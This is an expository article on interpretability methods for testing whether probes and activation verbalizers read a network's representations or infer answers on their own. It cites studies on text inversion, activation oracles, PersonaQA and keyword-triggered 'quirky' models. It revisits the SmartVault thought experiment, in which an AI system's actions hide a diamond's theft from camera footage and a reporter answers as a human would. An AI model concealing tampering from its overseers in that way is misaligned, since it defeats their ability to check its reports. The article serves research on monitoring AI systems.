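# Testing whether a probe's answers depend on the representations it reads

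## Why a correct answer does not show what a probe is reading

Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers from the previous layer's list. These numbers are the network's activations, or hidden states. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a separate list for every token, often thousands of numbers long. People can't tell what information these lists contain by looking at them, so researchers train a second model to extract it. The most common is the probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts one property, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a film review is favourable. The network under study is the target network. A reader is any model trained or prompted to answer questions from the target network's activations, and a probe is the simplest kind.

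A probe can answer correctly for two reasons. The target network may have computed the answer, which the probe then reads from the activations. Or the activations may simply preserve the network's input, and the probe recovers that input and works out the answer itself. Researchers usually judge a probe by its accuracy on held-out examples, which can be the same in both cases.

### Probes, verbalizers and reporters

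Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write the linear probe as

ŷ = g(W h + b),

where h is the list of activations at a chosen layer, W and b are weights that the probe learns from labelled examples, and g turns the raw scores into a prediction. A linear probe can only weigh each activation and add up the results. A nonlinear probe has one or more hidden layers of its own and can combine activations before it decides, which lets it extract more and also lets it compute more.

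A verbalizer is a reader that is a language model and answers in words. Patchscopes, a method from 2024, needs no training when the verbalizer and the target network are the same model. The researcher runs the verbalizer on a prompt that pairs a few words with themselves (cat with cat, hello with hello) and ends in a question mark, replaces its activation at the question mark with one from the target network, and looks at what it writes next. LatentQA instead fine-tunes the verbalizer on triples of an activation, a question about it and the right answer. Activation oracles are verbalizers trained in a similar way on many kinds of question.

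A verbalizer has a lot of knowledge of its own, so its correct answers are harder to interpret than those of a small probe. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) give the example of a verbalizer that has to name the country of origin of a person called Alice. The target network may have retrieved the country, and the verbalizer reads it from the activations. Or the activations may convey only Alice's name, and the verbalizer answers from what it has itself learned about her. Li and colleagues call information privileged if a researcher can get it by inspecting the network's internal states but not by prompting the network. The verbalizer's answer conveys privileged information only in the first case, but the answer is the same in both.

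The distinction matters most where nobody can check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes such a case, in which an AI system runs the machinery of the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond. The system contains a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to human judges. Some sequences are too complicated for the judges to follow, and one of these may let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its computation, although the footage shows no sign of it.

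Christiano and colleagues therefore want a reader, attached to the target network, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" In this literature, the reader is called the "reporter" and the target network the "predictor". *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a short account of the same problem by the research group EleutherAI, explains why asking a model what it thinks is a poor substitute. Language models learn to continue text, and people often write false things, so the most likely continuation is not always true.

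Training the reporter requires labelled answers, which humans can supply only for scenes they understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator restates in human terms what the predictor has worked out about the room. The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, then infers what a human who saw them would conclude. The two give identical answers on every scene that humans labelled correctly, so they have identical training loss on those scenes. If humans mislabelled a few scenes, the human simulator does better because it reproduces the mistakes. A table in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares their answers. Both answer yes when the diamond is there, but when it is gone and the footage still shows it, the human simulator answers yes and the direct translator answers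 no.

This is a thought experiment, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. They show that a perfect score on the labelled scenes doesn't settle which reporter training has found. The human simulator is a clear example of reader-side inference, in which the reader computes an answer that the target network has not itself computed at the place being read. The reporter reaches the answer "The diamond is there" by its own computation, although the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone.

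### What activations preserve of the input

A network with no random steps always produces the same activations h(s) for the same input s, so a reader r's answer, r(h(s)), is also a function of s. If h never maps two different inputs to the same activations, it has an inverse. Then for any quantity f(s) that can be computed from the input, there is a reader that gets it from the activations by recovering s and applying f. If h loses some of the input, the same argument holds for the part it preserves.

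Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, put this in terms of mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let T be a linguistic property such as part of speech, S the sentence, and BERT(S) the activations that BERT, an early language model, computes from it. Processing a variable can never add information about T. Hence

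I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S).

The chain of inequalities begins and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal, and BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we can learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representations.

Their proof assumes that different sentences always give different activations. They thought this assumption mild, and Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved a version of it in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* for decoder-only transformers, the architecture of most current language models. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their final activations is a function of the network's weights. With the usual components, this function is real-analytic (a strong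 form of smoothness), so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. Nikolaou and colleagues give one setting of the weights for which the distance is not zero, so it cannot be zero everywhere. Randomly initialized weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same final activation. They then show that this probability is still zero after a finite number of gradient-descent steps.

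The theorem treats activations as real numbers, but computers store them with finite precision, so experiments are also needed to check for collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model they tried. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart, a thousand times their threshold for a collision. They also recovered prompts from activations. Their algorithm works from left to right. At each position, it runs the network on the text recovered so far plus a candidate token, and keeps the candidate whose activation matches. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. Collisions can still be created deliberately. If two words are given exactly the same starting vector, swapping one for the other leaves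 the activations in every later layer unchanged.

The theorem does not guarantee that a probe can recover the input in practice. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that a one-to-one map guarantees a single correct answer, but that answer still has to be found. The algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues needs the target network's weights and the activations at every position, and a linear probe on one token's activations has neither. A verbalizer could more plausibly recover the input. Li and colleagues trained models on 8.8 million text passages to reconstruct the input from activations. The models did this accurately when they received a whole layer, and less well when they received one token's activations. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the injectivity proof to a model's output distribution, the probabilities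 it assigns to each possible next token, and notes that trained models can often recover the input from these too.

Activations depend on the target network's weights as well as the input, and the weights may hold knowledge that a given reader lacks. If the target network has learned where Alice comes from, her country can show up in the activations although it is not in the text. A reader with unlimited computing power and a copy of the weights could rerun the network on the input, so in the information-theoretic sense the activations add nothing. But a reader without the weights has to get the country from the activations or from its own memory, so it still makes sense to ask whether that reader needs the activations.

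### How much of the score belongs to the probe

John Hewitt and Percy Liang asked in 2019 whether a probe with high accuracy has found linguistic structure in a representation or has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy because the two are the same in terms of information, and they recommend the strongest probe available. That advice is sound for measuring mutual information, but it seems almost counterproductive for finding out what the target network has computed, because a stronger probe can compute more by itself. Barez and colleagues distinguish between a property that can be computed from a representation and one that is encoded in it.

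Pimentel and colleagues' own measurements show that actual probes fall short of perfect ones. They compared probes on BERT with probes on fastText, a method that gives each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. In theory, BERT's activations cannot hold less information about a word's part of speech than the word alone does. Yet the BERT probes did better in only five of eleven languages and slightly worse in the others, which Pimentel and colleagues attributed to probes learning from limited data. They concluded that the field should study how easily a probe can extract a property, but admitted that they had no good definition of ease of extraction.

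Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, tried to measure the probe's own contribution. They trained a language model on a million short programs that steer a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. Each training text gave the starting grid, the final grid and the list of actions, but not the grids in between. They then trained probes on the model's activations to predict the robot's position after each action, which way it faced and whether it faced a rock. A probe might succeed because the model keeps track of the robot, or because the probe reads the actions from the activations and learns from its own labels what each action does. So Jin and Rinard trained a second probe on the same activations, with labels from a world in which the commands had exchanged meanings (turn right made the robot turn left, turn left made it move, and move made it turn right). The model had never learned that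 world, so the second probe's score is a rough measure of what a probe can learn on its own. They subtracted it from the first probe's score and credited the rest to the model.

The subtraction changed the order of the results. For grids after 6 to 10 actions, which the model had seen as final grids in training, a probe with two hidden layers scored about 51%, and the subtraction left about 15 points. For grids after fewer or more actions, which the model had never seen, the same kind of probe scored about 58%, but the subtraction left only about 7 points. Someone who looked only at raw accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the model represents the unseen grids better. The method depends on the choice of alternative world. When Jin and Rinard only exchanged left and right, the difference was around zero, which they attribute to the labels being too similar, since the robot's path usually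 came out as a mirror image.

The inference a probe performs itself can be simple. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for signs that a language model represents the path it did not choose in a small symbolic maze. The design was flawed in an exploratory stage because a decoder that could identify the chosen candidate could get the unchosen one by elimination.

### Two bits and two readers

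A network small enough to write out in full shows the problem without these complications. Its input is two random bits, a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One layer holds three numbers (a, b, c), where c = a XOR b, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The network outputs c.

Two readers must each report a XOR b from that layer. Reader 1 reports the third number, c. Reader 2 does not use c and computes the XOR from a and b.

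| a | b | c | Network's output | Reader 1 | Reader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reader that uses c and a reader that computes a XOR b both answer all four possible inputs correctly, so a larger test set would not distinguish them. Mutual information does not distinguish them either, because c alone and the pair (a, b) each carry one bit about the answer. The readers can give different answers only if something makes c differ from a XOR b, such as a tester overwriting c.

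Reader 2 would score just as well on the input itself, before the network had computed anything. Its answer there is reader-side inference in the strict sense. At the layer that holds c, Reader 2 does the same calculation even though the network has already computed c, so its success is no more informative about the network than it was at the input.

A common remedy is to use only linear probes, and in this example it works. No threshold on a weighted sum of a and b reproduces XOR; the best one gets 3 of the 4 inputs right. A linear probe that scores 4 out of 4 must therefore be using c. But suppose the layer also held a fourth number, d = a AND b, which the network had computed for some other purpose. Then a + b − 2d equals a XOR b on all four inputs, and a linear probe with those weights gets everything right without using c. So whether a linear probe's perfect score shows that it uses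 c depends on what else the layer contains, and nobody knows that for a real network with thousands of numbers per token.

### Four questions that accuracy runs together

Asking whether a probe "really" reads the network combines at least four questions, and answering yes to any one of them does not settle the others.

In the two-bit case, neither reader needs the activations to answer correctly, because a model that receives a and b as text and can compute XOR also scores 4 out of 4. Reader 1 does read c, but its score on this task cannot show that. A task about a fact that only the target network has learned could show it.

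Barez and colleagues warn that a representation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. In the two-bit network, a and b are such leftovers once c has been computed, because the output depends on c alone. Reader 2 therefore accurately reads information that the network no longer uses. Amnesic probing tests whether a network uses a property by removing it from the activations and checking whether the output changes.

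A network can use a value for something other than what the probe's label suggests. The SmartVault predictor, for example, presumably has an internal value for "the camera will show a diamond", which it needs to produce the footage. If a reporter reads that value and outputs that the diamond is on the pedestal, it is reading something the predictor uses, but the label is wrong. Testing the claimed role requires changing the value and checking whether the output changes as that role predicts. Interchange interventions do this by substituting the value from another input.

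When the network and the input agree, a correct answer doesn't show which one the probe follows. They always agree on ordinary two-bit inputs, because the network is always right. Real networks can disagree with the input, because they make mistakes and pick up false facts, and a predictor may represent a theft that the footage conceals. A probe is most useful to an overseer in these cases, but ordinary test sets contain few of them because the people who write the labels work from the input.

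| Question | Test | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reader need the activations? | Text-only baseline | Gives a comparable model the input text and the question, without the activations |
| Does the network use the information read? | Erasure, as in amnesic probing | Edits the activations to make a property unreadable and watches the network's output |
| Does the value read play the role claimed for it? | Interchange intervention | Sets one internal value to what it was on another input and compares the output with the predicted one |
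| When network and input disagree, which does the reader follow? | Conflict cases | Scores the reader on items where the network's conclusion differs from what the input, or the reader's own knowledge, implies |

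## Checking whether the reader needs the activations at all

The easiest checks on a reader don't change the target network. The tester changes what the reader receives, asks the same questions and compares the scores. There are four of these checks, and it makes sense to run them in the order below because an early result can make the later ones unnecessary.

### The four runs

The tester first gives the reader the question without any activations. With a verbalizer, this means leaving the activation out of its prompt or replacing it with zeros. Any score above chance then comes from the verbalizer's own knowledge or from the question, since some questions suggest a particular answer. If the score doesn't fall at all, the reader doesn't need activations for this test set. A large fall is harder to interpret. A reader that received activations on every training example was never trained on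 an empty slot, so some of the fall may come from the unfamiliar input.

To test whether the reader uses the activations, the tester can keep the question and swap in activations from a different input, which are still the kind the reader normally receives. If the reader gives the same answer as before, it is ignoring the activations. If it gives the right answer for the other input, it is getting information from them. An answer that merely changes is weaker evidence, because the reader could be using the activations as a source of randomness.

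Neither run shows what information the reader gets from the activations. It may be getting only the input text. So the tester next runs the text-only baseline, giving a comparable model just the text and the question. If that model does as well as the reader, the questions can be answered without the target network's activations. If the reader does better, either the activations contain something the other model can't work out from the text, or the reader's training gave it an advantage.

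In the last run, reconstruct-then-answer, one model turns the activations back into text, and a second model answers from that text without seeing the activations. The text-only baseline shows that the input is enough to answer the questions, so this run tests whether enough of the input can be recovered from the activations. If the two-stage score matches the reader's, the reader could have got its whole score by recovering the text, a shortcut that researchers call text inversion. If the two-stage score is lower, either the reader uses something besides the text or one of the two models performed poorly.

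### Older controls for small probes

A linear probe has no world knowledge and receives no question, so researchers first controlled for its abilities in other ways. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019. The researcher gives every word a random label, keeps that label wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels have no linguistic content, so the probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If accuracy is high and selectivity is low, the probe may have learned the task itself. Jin and Rinard later used a version of the same idea when they exchanged the commands in their robot world.

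Another old control is to train the probe on a network with random weights. If the probe does as well there as on the trained network, it can learn the property from the input alone, since random weights almost always preserve the input.

Text baselines are also useful for testing small probes. In the maze study, Sion trained a probe to find the path the model had not chosen and tested it once, on held-out data. Its paired accuracy was 0.020 over 293 pairs, against 0.195 for a baseline that received the text and the model's choice. Sion treats such comparisons as part of defining what the probe is supposed to detect. He also warns that a failed probe is evidence about that probe and does not show that the network lacks the representation.

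### Answering from the text and from a reconstruction

Li and colleagues ran the text-only comparison on six sets of questions that earlier researchers had used to show that verbalizers work. The questions ask for a country's currency, a food from that country, an athlete's sport or playing position, the company behind a product, or a star's constellation. The trained verbalizer was Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on LatentQA and given one layer's activations for every token. Patchscopes used the same model without the fine-tuning and received one token's activation. The text-only model was also Llama 3 and received the input and the question as ordinary text. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

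On Llama 3, the trained verbalizer and the text-only model both averaged 0.64, and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. On Ministral, a model of similar size, they averaged 0.61, 0.68 and 0.27 respectively. Patchscopes did badly even though the scoring favoured it, since Li and colleagues inserted the activation at each of the verbalizer's layers in turn and counted the answer as correct if any attempt succeeded.

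The two methods tie on Llama 3 only on average. The verbalizer had a statistically significant lead on athletes (0.84 against 0.76 for the sport, 0.66 against 0.59 for the position), but it scored lower on foods (0.45 against 0.58). The lead on athletes could mean that Llama 3's activations contain information about them that the same model doesn't output when prompted, or it could be an artefact of the scoring. LatentQA trains the verbalizer to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model may use up its 20 tokens before it reaches the answer, a disadvantage that Li and colleagues mention.

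In the reconstruction run, one of the reconstruction models, a copy of Llama 3, rebuilt the input from layer 15 activations. Plain Llama 3 and a Llama 3 fine-tuned on LatentQA's questions with text in place of activations then each answered from the rebuilt text.

| Task (Llama 3) | Trained verbalizer | Text-only | Reconstruction, tuned model answers | Reconstruction, plain model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
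| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Country's food | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

When the tuned model answers from reconstructed text, it matches the verbalizer on currencies (0.79 each) but scores far lower on athletes' sports (0.39 against 0.84). Most of that gap comes from the tuned model's answers and very little from lost text, because the plain model scores 0.76 on both the reconstructed and the original sports sentences. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the verbalizer gets something from the activations besides the text. Across all six tasks, the plain model does about as well on reconstructions as on originals, so one layer of activations preserves practically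 everything it uses to answer.

All the scores are lower when only one token's activation is available. Reconstruction still compared well with Patchscopes when both used layer 15. On currencies, the tuned model scored 0.42 using text that a small model had reconstructed from a single activation, while Patchscopes scored 0.11.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, turned this control into a method. Their first model rebuilds the source text from one activation without seeing any question, and a separate model answers from the rebuilt text, which a person can inspect. They tested the method on passages of at most 64 tokens, with questions about the gist and the details. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target network, it scored 0.608, against 0.423 for an activation oracle and 0.475 for LatentQA. After ordinary training alone it had scored 0.458, below LatentQA.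 The gain came from four further rounds in which they rewarded reconstructions that let the second model answer correctly. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because the second model was the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B, while the rival verbalizers had 8 billion parameters and answered the questions themselves. Still, the result shows that text inversion can score well on a benchmark of questions about the source text.

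### Activation oracles where the text does not help

Activation oracles are trained mostly to predict words near the position that an activation comes from, so they get a lot of practice at text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues, who introduced these readers in *Activation Oracles* (2025), acknowledged that on some common tasks, reading activations may not be worth the added complexity compared with simpler approaches. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), Jakkli and colleagues tested the public oracles for Alibaba's Qwen3 models on three tasks designed so that text inversion could not help. On all three, the oracles did no better than chance, or barely better.

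In one task, the target network received an arithmetic problem and the oracle had to predict its answer from the activations before the network wrote anything. The numbers 10 and 12 appeared among the oracle's predictions for every problem, including ones whose answers were 138 and −8369.

In the missing-information test, the words stay the same while the activations are swapped. Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of problems. One version of each contained all the necessary facts, such as the length and width of a swimming pool, and the other left some out, for instance by giving only the pool's floor area. From the model's reasoning they took 54 fragments that fit either version, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle received activations for each fragment twice, once from the complete problem and once from the incomplete one. It gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases and never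 identified the missing fact.

That result could mean that the oracle was insensitive to a difference in the activations, or that the target network did not represent that anything was missing, in which case there was no difference to find. A failed run can be evidence against the reader only if another method, such as a trained probe, can find the information in the same activations.

The oracles did better at explaining why a model backtracks, that is, why it interrupts its reasoning, often with "Wait", and changes course. About a tenth of their answers were both correct and specific. When Jakkli and colleagues discarded the cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text, about 5% of the roughly 2,300 remained. They then edited the earlier reasoning to give the model a different reason to backtrack, but left the probed words unchanged. In one case, they replaced an algebraic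 check that 17 × 23 = 391 with a check of the last digit. The oracle's explanation changed accordingly, but "units digit" appeared immediately before the probed words. Across the 15 edited cases, every correct update repeated a keyword from just before the probed words. Each token's activation carries information about earlier tokens, so the oracle can still recover the preceding words when the probed words stay the same.

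The no-activation run was most informative on censored topics. Qwen3 avoids or denies facts about the 1989 Tiananmen protests and the persecution of Falun Gong that it evidently learned in training, and Jakkli and colleagues tested whether an oracle could extract them. The oracle did produce such facts, but it is itself a fine-tuned Qwen3 and has learned the same facts. It produced censored material more readily without activations than with them, apparently because the fine-tuning had weakened its own censorship. An ordinary copy of Qwen3 given the transcript also did about as well on most prompts, and sometimes better. An auditor who saw only the run with activations could easily have concluded that the oracle had extracted censored facts from the target network's activations.

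The oracle sometimes did better than a model that saw only text. When Jakkli and colleagues added a weak "pirate" signal to the target network's activations, the oracle detected it while the generated text still looked normal to a language model. On multiple-choice questions about backtracking, the oracle got 66%, against 47% for a model that saw only the probed words. That is a difference of three questions out of 15, so it is weak evidence. The pirate result is stronger evidence because the text gave a reader almost no clues.

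### Training against text inversion, and AObench

If the training causes the problem, different training might fix it. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) replaced the LatentQA questions, which are about details of a user's prompt, with questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet split a chain of thought written by the target network in two, then wrote a question about the second part that should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the first part's activations. An oracle trained on such questions gains less from recovering the text. Bauer and colleagues also trained the oracle on text that the target network had generated, fed it five neighbouring layers instead of one, and injected the activations more strongly.

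Bauer and colleagues measured the effect with AObench, a suite of eleven evaluations they built that reuses several of the tasks above (sycophancy, missing information, hidden numbers, backtracking). It adjusts scores so that guessing earns zero. The original recipe scored 0.244 and the full new one 0.435. Changing only the questions raised the score to 0.310, and changing only the training text raised it to 0.274. They still call the capability gains marginal, and say the new oracles are mainly more pleasant to use because they are less vague.

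In one AObench evaluation, a swapped-activation run, the oracle receives activations for identical tokens preceded by different contexts, and a judge checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. Bauer and colleagues consider this a relatively clean test, and their oracles got considerably better at it. It shares the weakness of the "units digit" case, since the oracle may be recovering words from the earlier context. Bauer and colleagues also tried rewarding oracles directly for changing their answers in this way, which helped on some evaluations and hurt on others.

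Bauer and colleagues dispute one of the negative results. Oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question, so their accuracy can be at chance even when they tend to give "Yes" a higher score on the items where it is correct. On a sycophancy task, where the oracle must detect that the model is adopting the user's preferred answer, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) The bias towards "No" can't fully explain the negative result, because Jakkli and colleagues also measured AUC and got 0.60 on their own small sycophancy set. To show that the oracle needs the activations, the AUC of 0.83 would also have to be compared with a text-only baseline.

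Bauer and colleagues do report such a baseline for backtracking. With the last token's activation alone, the oracle's explanations scored 1.26 out of 5. With 20 tokens it matched plain Qwen3-8B reading the full text, and with 50 it scored 2.10 and did better. But plain Qwen3-8B had none of the oracle's training. A fairer baseline would be a model that gets the same training but receives the text instead of the activations. They trained one early in the project, and it did about as well as the oracle. They mention this only in a footnote and say they are too uncertain about the run to offer it as strong evidence. It is a pity they didn't follow it up, because this comparison would remove the oracle's training as an explanation for its lead.

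### The same text in three networks

The cleanest way to rule out text inversion is to keep the entire text constant and change the network. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did this in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, using a different kind of verbalizer, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had trained together with a second model in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The verbalizer writes a short description of an activation, and the second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. This requires no correct answers from people, but the descriptions can contain false claims about the input.

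Torrielli and colleagues used three fine-tuned copies of each of four base models. Each copy hints at a different secret word (moon, ship or snow) without ever saying it. They applied each base model's verbalizer, unchanged, to that model's three copies. The prompts asking for the secret were identical across the copies and contained none of the three words. On those prompts, the verbalizer named the copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another copy's word at 2.8% at most.

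A model that got only the text would have to respond to all three copies the same way, so the difference must come from the activations. This is much stronger evidence than a lead over a text-only score, but it doesn't show how the verbalizer arrives at the word. The activations might contain "moon" itself, or only the hints that the copy is preparing to give, from which a capable language model could guess the word.

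### Which text-only model to compare with

The result of a text-only baseline also depends on which model reads the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for information that a model represents about a text but can't report, such as the age group of a blog's author, when a book was written, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. Qwen3-8B had to identify each of these from either the text or verbalizations of four to eight of its own activations. It did better with the verbalizations for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the request they tried.

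The verbalizations pass the test if Qwen3-8B is the baseline. Bazzani and Mossing then gave the text to Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, which did much better than Qwen3-8B had done with the verbalizations. An auditor who can use Opus 4.8 would do better to have it read the text, so for practical purposes the verbalizations fail. For someone studying Qwen3-8B, the relevant baseline is Qwen3-8B, but the verbalizer has had a long training that plain Qwen3-8B has not. That training may have made it better at guessing an author's age from a recovered passage, and only a comparison with a copy of Qwen3-8B given the same training could rule this out.

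Activations may not help any reader answer some questions. Bazzani and Mossing cite a result by Karvonen and colleagues, who tried to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than a baseline that had only the transcript.

### What a tie with the text-only model means

The verbalizer in Li and colleagues' comparison must be using the activations, even though the scores tie at 0.64. It never sees the input text, so it has no other way to find out which country or athlete a question is about. But because of the tie, these questions can't be used to tell whether the verbalizer reports Llama 3's conclusions or only recovers a name and looks up the rest in its own memory.

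All four runs give the same results for the two readers from the two-bit network, one reporting c and the other computing a XOR b. When the tester sets all the activations to zero, both answer 0 and are right on two of the four inputs. When the tester substitutes activations from another input, both give the right answer for that other input. The text-only model is right on all four inputs, as is a model that first recovers a and b from the activations.

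We should even expect a tie when the text-only model is a copy of the target network, since the copy recomputes the same activations from the text. Bauer and colleagues make this point about their text-only twin. They argue that if the twin matched the oracle on every task, the oracle would be no better for monitoring a model, but it could still be used to test whether a particular activation contains a particular piece of information.

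A reader that beats the baseline may still get only part of its answer from the activations and infer the rest, as the verbalizer might in the secret-word experiment. To tell whether the reader is reporting the target network's conclusion or inferring its own, the tester needs questions on which the two would differ, such as questions about invented people whose biographies Li and colleagues taught to the target network but not to the verbalizer.

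## Using cases where the network and the input disagree

A conflict case is a question on which the target network's conclusion differs from the one implied by the input or by the reader's own knowledge. Suppose the two-bit network were badly trained and computed c = 1 when both bits are 1. On that input, Reader 1 would report 1, and Reader 2, which computes a XOR b itself, would report 0.

### Making them disagree, and scoring the answers

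Researchers usually create the disagreement by training. They can teach the target network facts that the reader lacks, such as the biographies of people who don't exist. They can do the reverse and teach the reader facts that the target network lacks, so that a correct answer can't have come from the target. Or they can train the target network to make a particular mistake whenever a keyword appears in the prompt. Li and colleagues suggest two ways to find conflicts without special training: using models whose training data end on different dates, and collecting questions that two models answer differently. (A tester can also overwrite the activations directly, a method that a later section covers.)

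One accuracy figure isn't enough for these tests, because a wrong answer can be wrong in different ways. The tester needs three answer keys.

The first answer key lists what the target network learned. Training rarely teaches a network everything in the training texts, so the tester should question the network directly and drop the facts it can't recall. The second answer key lists what the probe would answer without the network's representations, using only its own knowledge and the input text. The tester should also drop questions on which the two keys agree, because a probe that ignores the representations would answer them the same way as one that reads them.

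The third key is the score that guessing would earn. If there are n equally common answers and the reader gets k independent tries, its chance of hitting the right one at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/n)^k.

With ten equally likely answers, the probability of guessing correctly at least once is 0.10 for one try, 0.41 for five and 0.97 for 32. Real answers aren't equally common (more people like football than curling), so a better chance baseline is the probe's score when it reads one person's activations and its answers are checked against another person's facts.

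A reader that reports the target network's conclusions should score well on the first key. A high score on the second key and a low score on the first suggests that the reader is inferring the answers itself. If both scores are at chance, the reader has got nothing useful from the activations, either because it can't read them or because the network had not retrieved the fact at that point.

### Models that err when "Bob" appears

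In an early design, a single network learned two ways of answering the same kind of question. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve sets of two-choice questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. With Bob in the prompt, they learned to accept a sum only when its first digit was one too high, and to judge whether one sentence implied another only by looking for words like "not" and "never".

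Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on Alice's prompts to predict Alice's answers. The probes could learn to track either the correct answer or whatever the model is about to output, since the two are the same for Alice. They then tested the probes on Bob's prompts, counting only the questions where Alice and Bob disagree. An AUC of 1 means that the probe follows the correct answer, and 0 means that it follows Bob's answer.

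In the middle layers the probes mostly followed the correct answer. To summarise this, Mallen and colleagues calculated

(AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the floor is a probe trained on Bob's answers and the ceiling a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap, and 75% when the probe trained on easy questions and had to judge hard ones.

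These models often represent the correct answer while they prepare to give a different one. This is unsurprising in the addition task, because a model has to work out the true sum before it can accept the wrong one that Bob prefers, but spotting a negation doesn't require working out the correct answer. The design separates what the network represents from what it outputs, but it doesn't rule out reader-side inference, because the correct answer follows from the question. A linear probe is unlikely to do the addition itself, but a verbalizer could, so the same score from a verbalizer would be much weaker evidence that the network represents the correct answer.

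### PersonaQA

Li and colleagues built PersonaQA to test verbalizers on questions whose answers are not in the input text. It describes 72 made-up people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the target network was trained on all of them, about 36,000 texts. The verbalizer was trained only on LatentQA, which does not include the biographies. In the test, they ran the target network on "My name is" followed by a person's name, and had the verbalizer complete phrases such as "The country of origin for".

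There are three versions. In the first, the attributes fit the stereotype the name suggests, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket. The second shuffles the attributes between people, so Aziz is a Frenchman who likes skiing. The third uses invented names and attributes, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

The table gives the results for the first two versions, with Llama 3.1 8B as both target network and verbalizer. The "repeated guessing" row is a control in which the same model answered many times without activations and was counted as correct if any answer was right. The last two rows are for the target network that learned the shuffled facts, but the answers were scored against the stereotypes.

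| Target learned | Answer key | Method | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped facts | Stereotyped facts | Text-only | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Stereotyped facts | Stereotyped facts | Patchscopes | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Stereotyped facts | Stereotyped facts | Trained verbalizer | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
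| Shuffled facts | Shuffled facts | Text-only | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Shuffled facts | Shuffled facts | Repeated guessing | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Shuffled facts | Shuffled facts | Patchscopes | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Shuffled facts | Shuffled facts | Trained verbalizer | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
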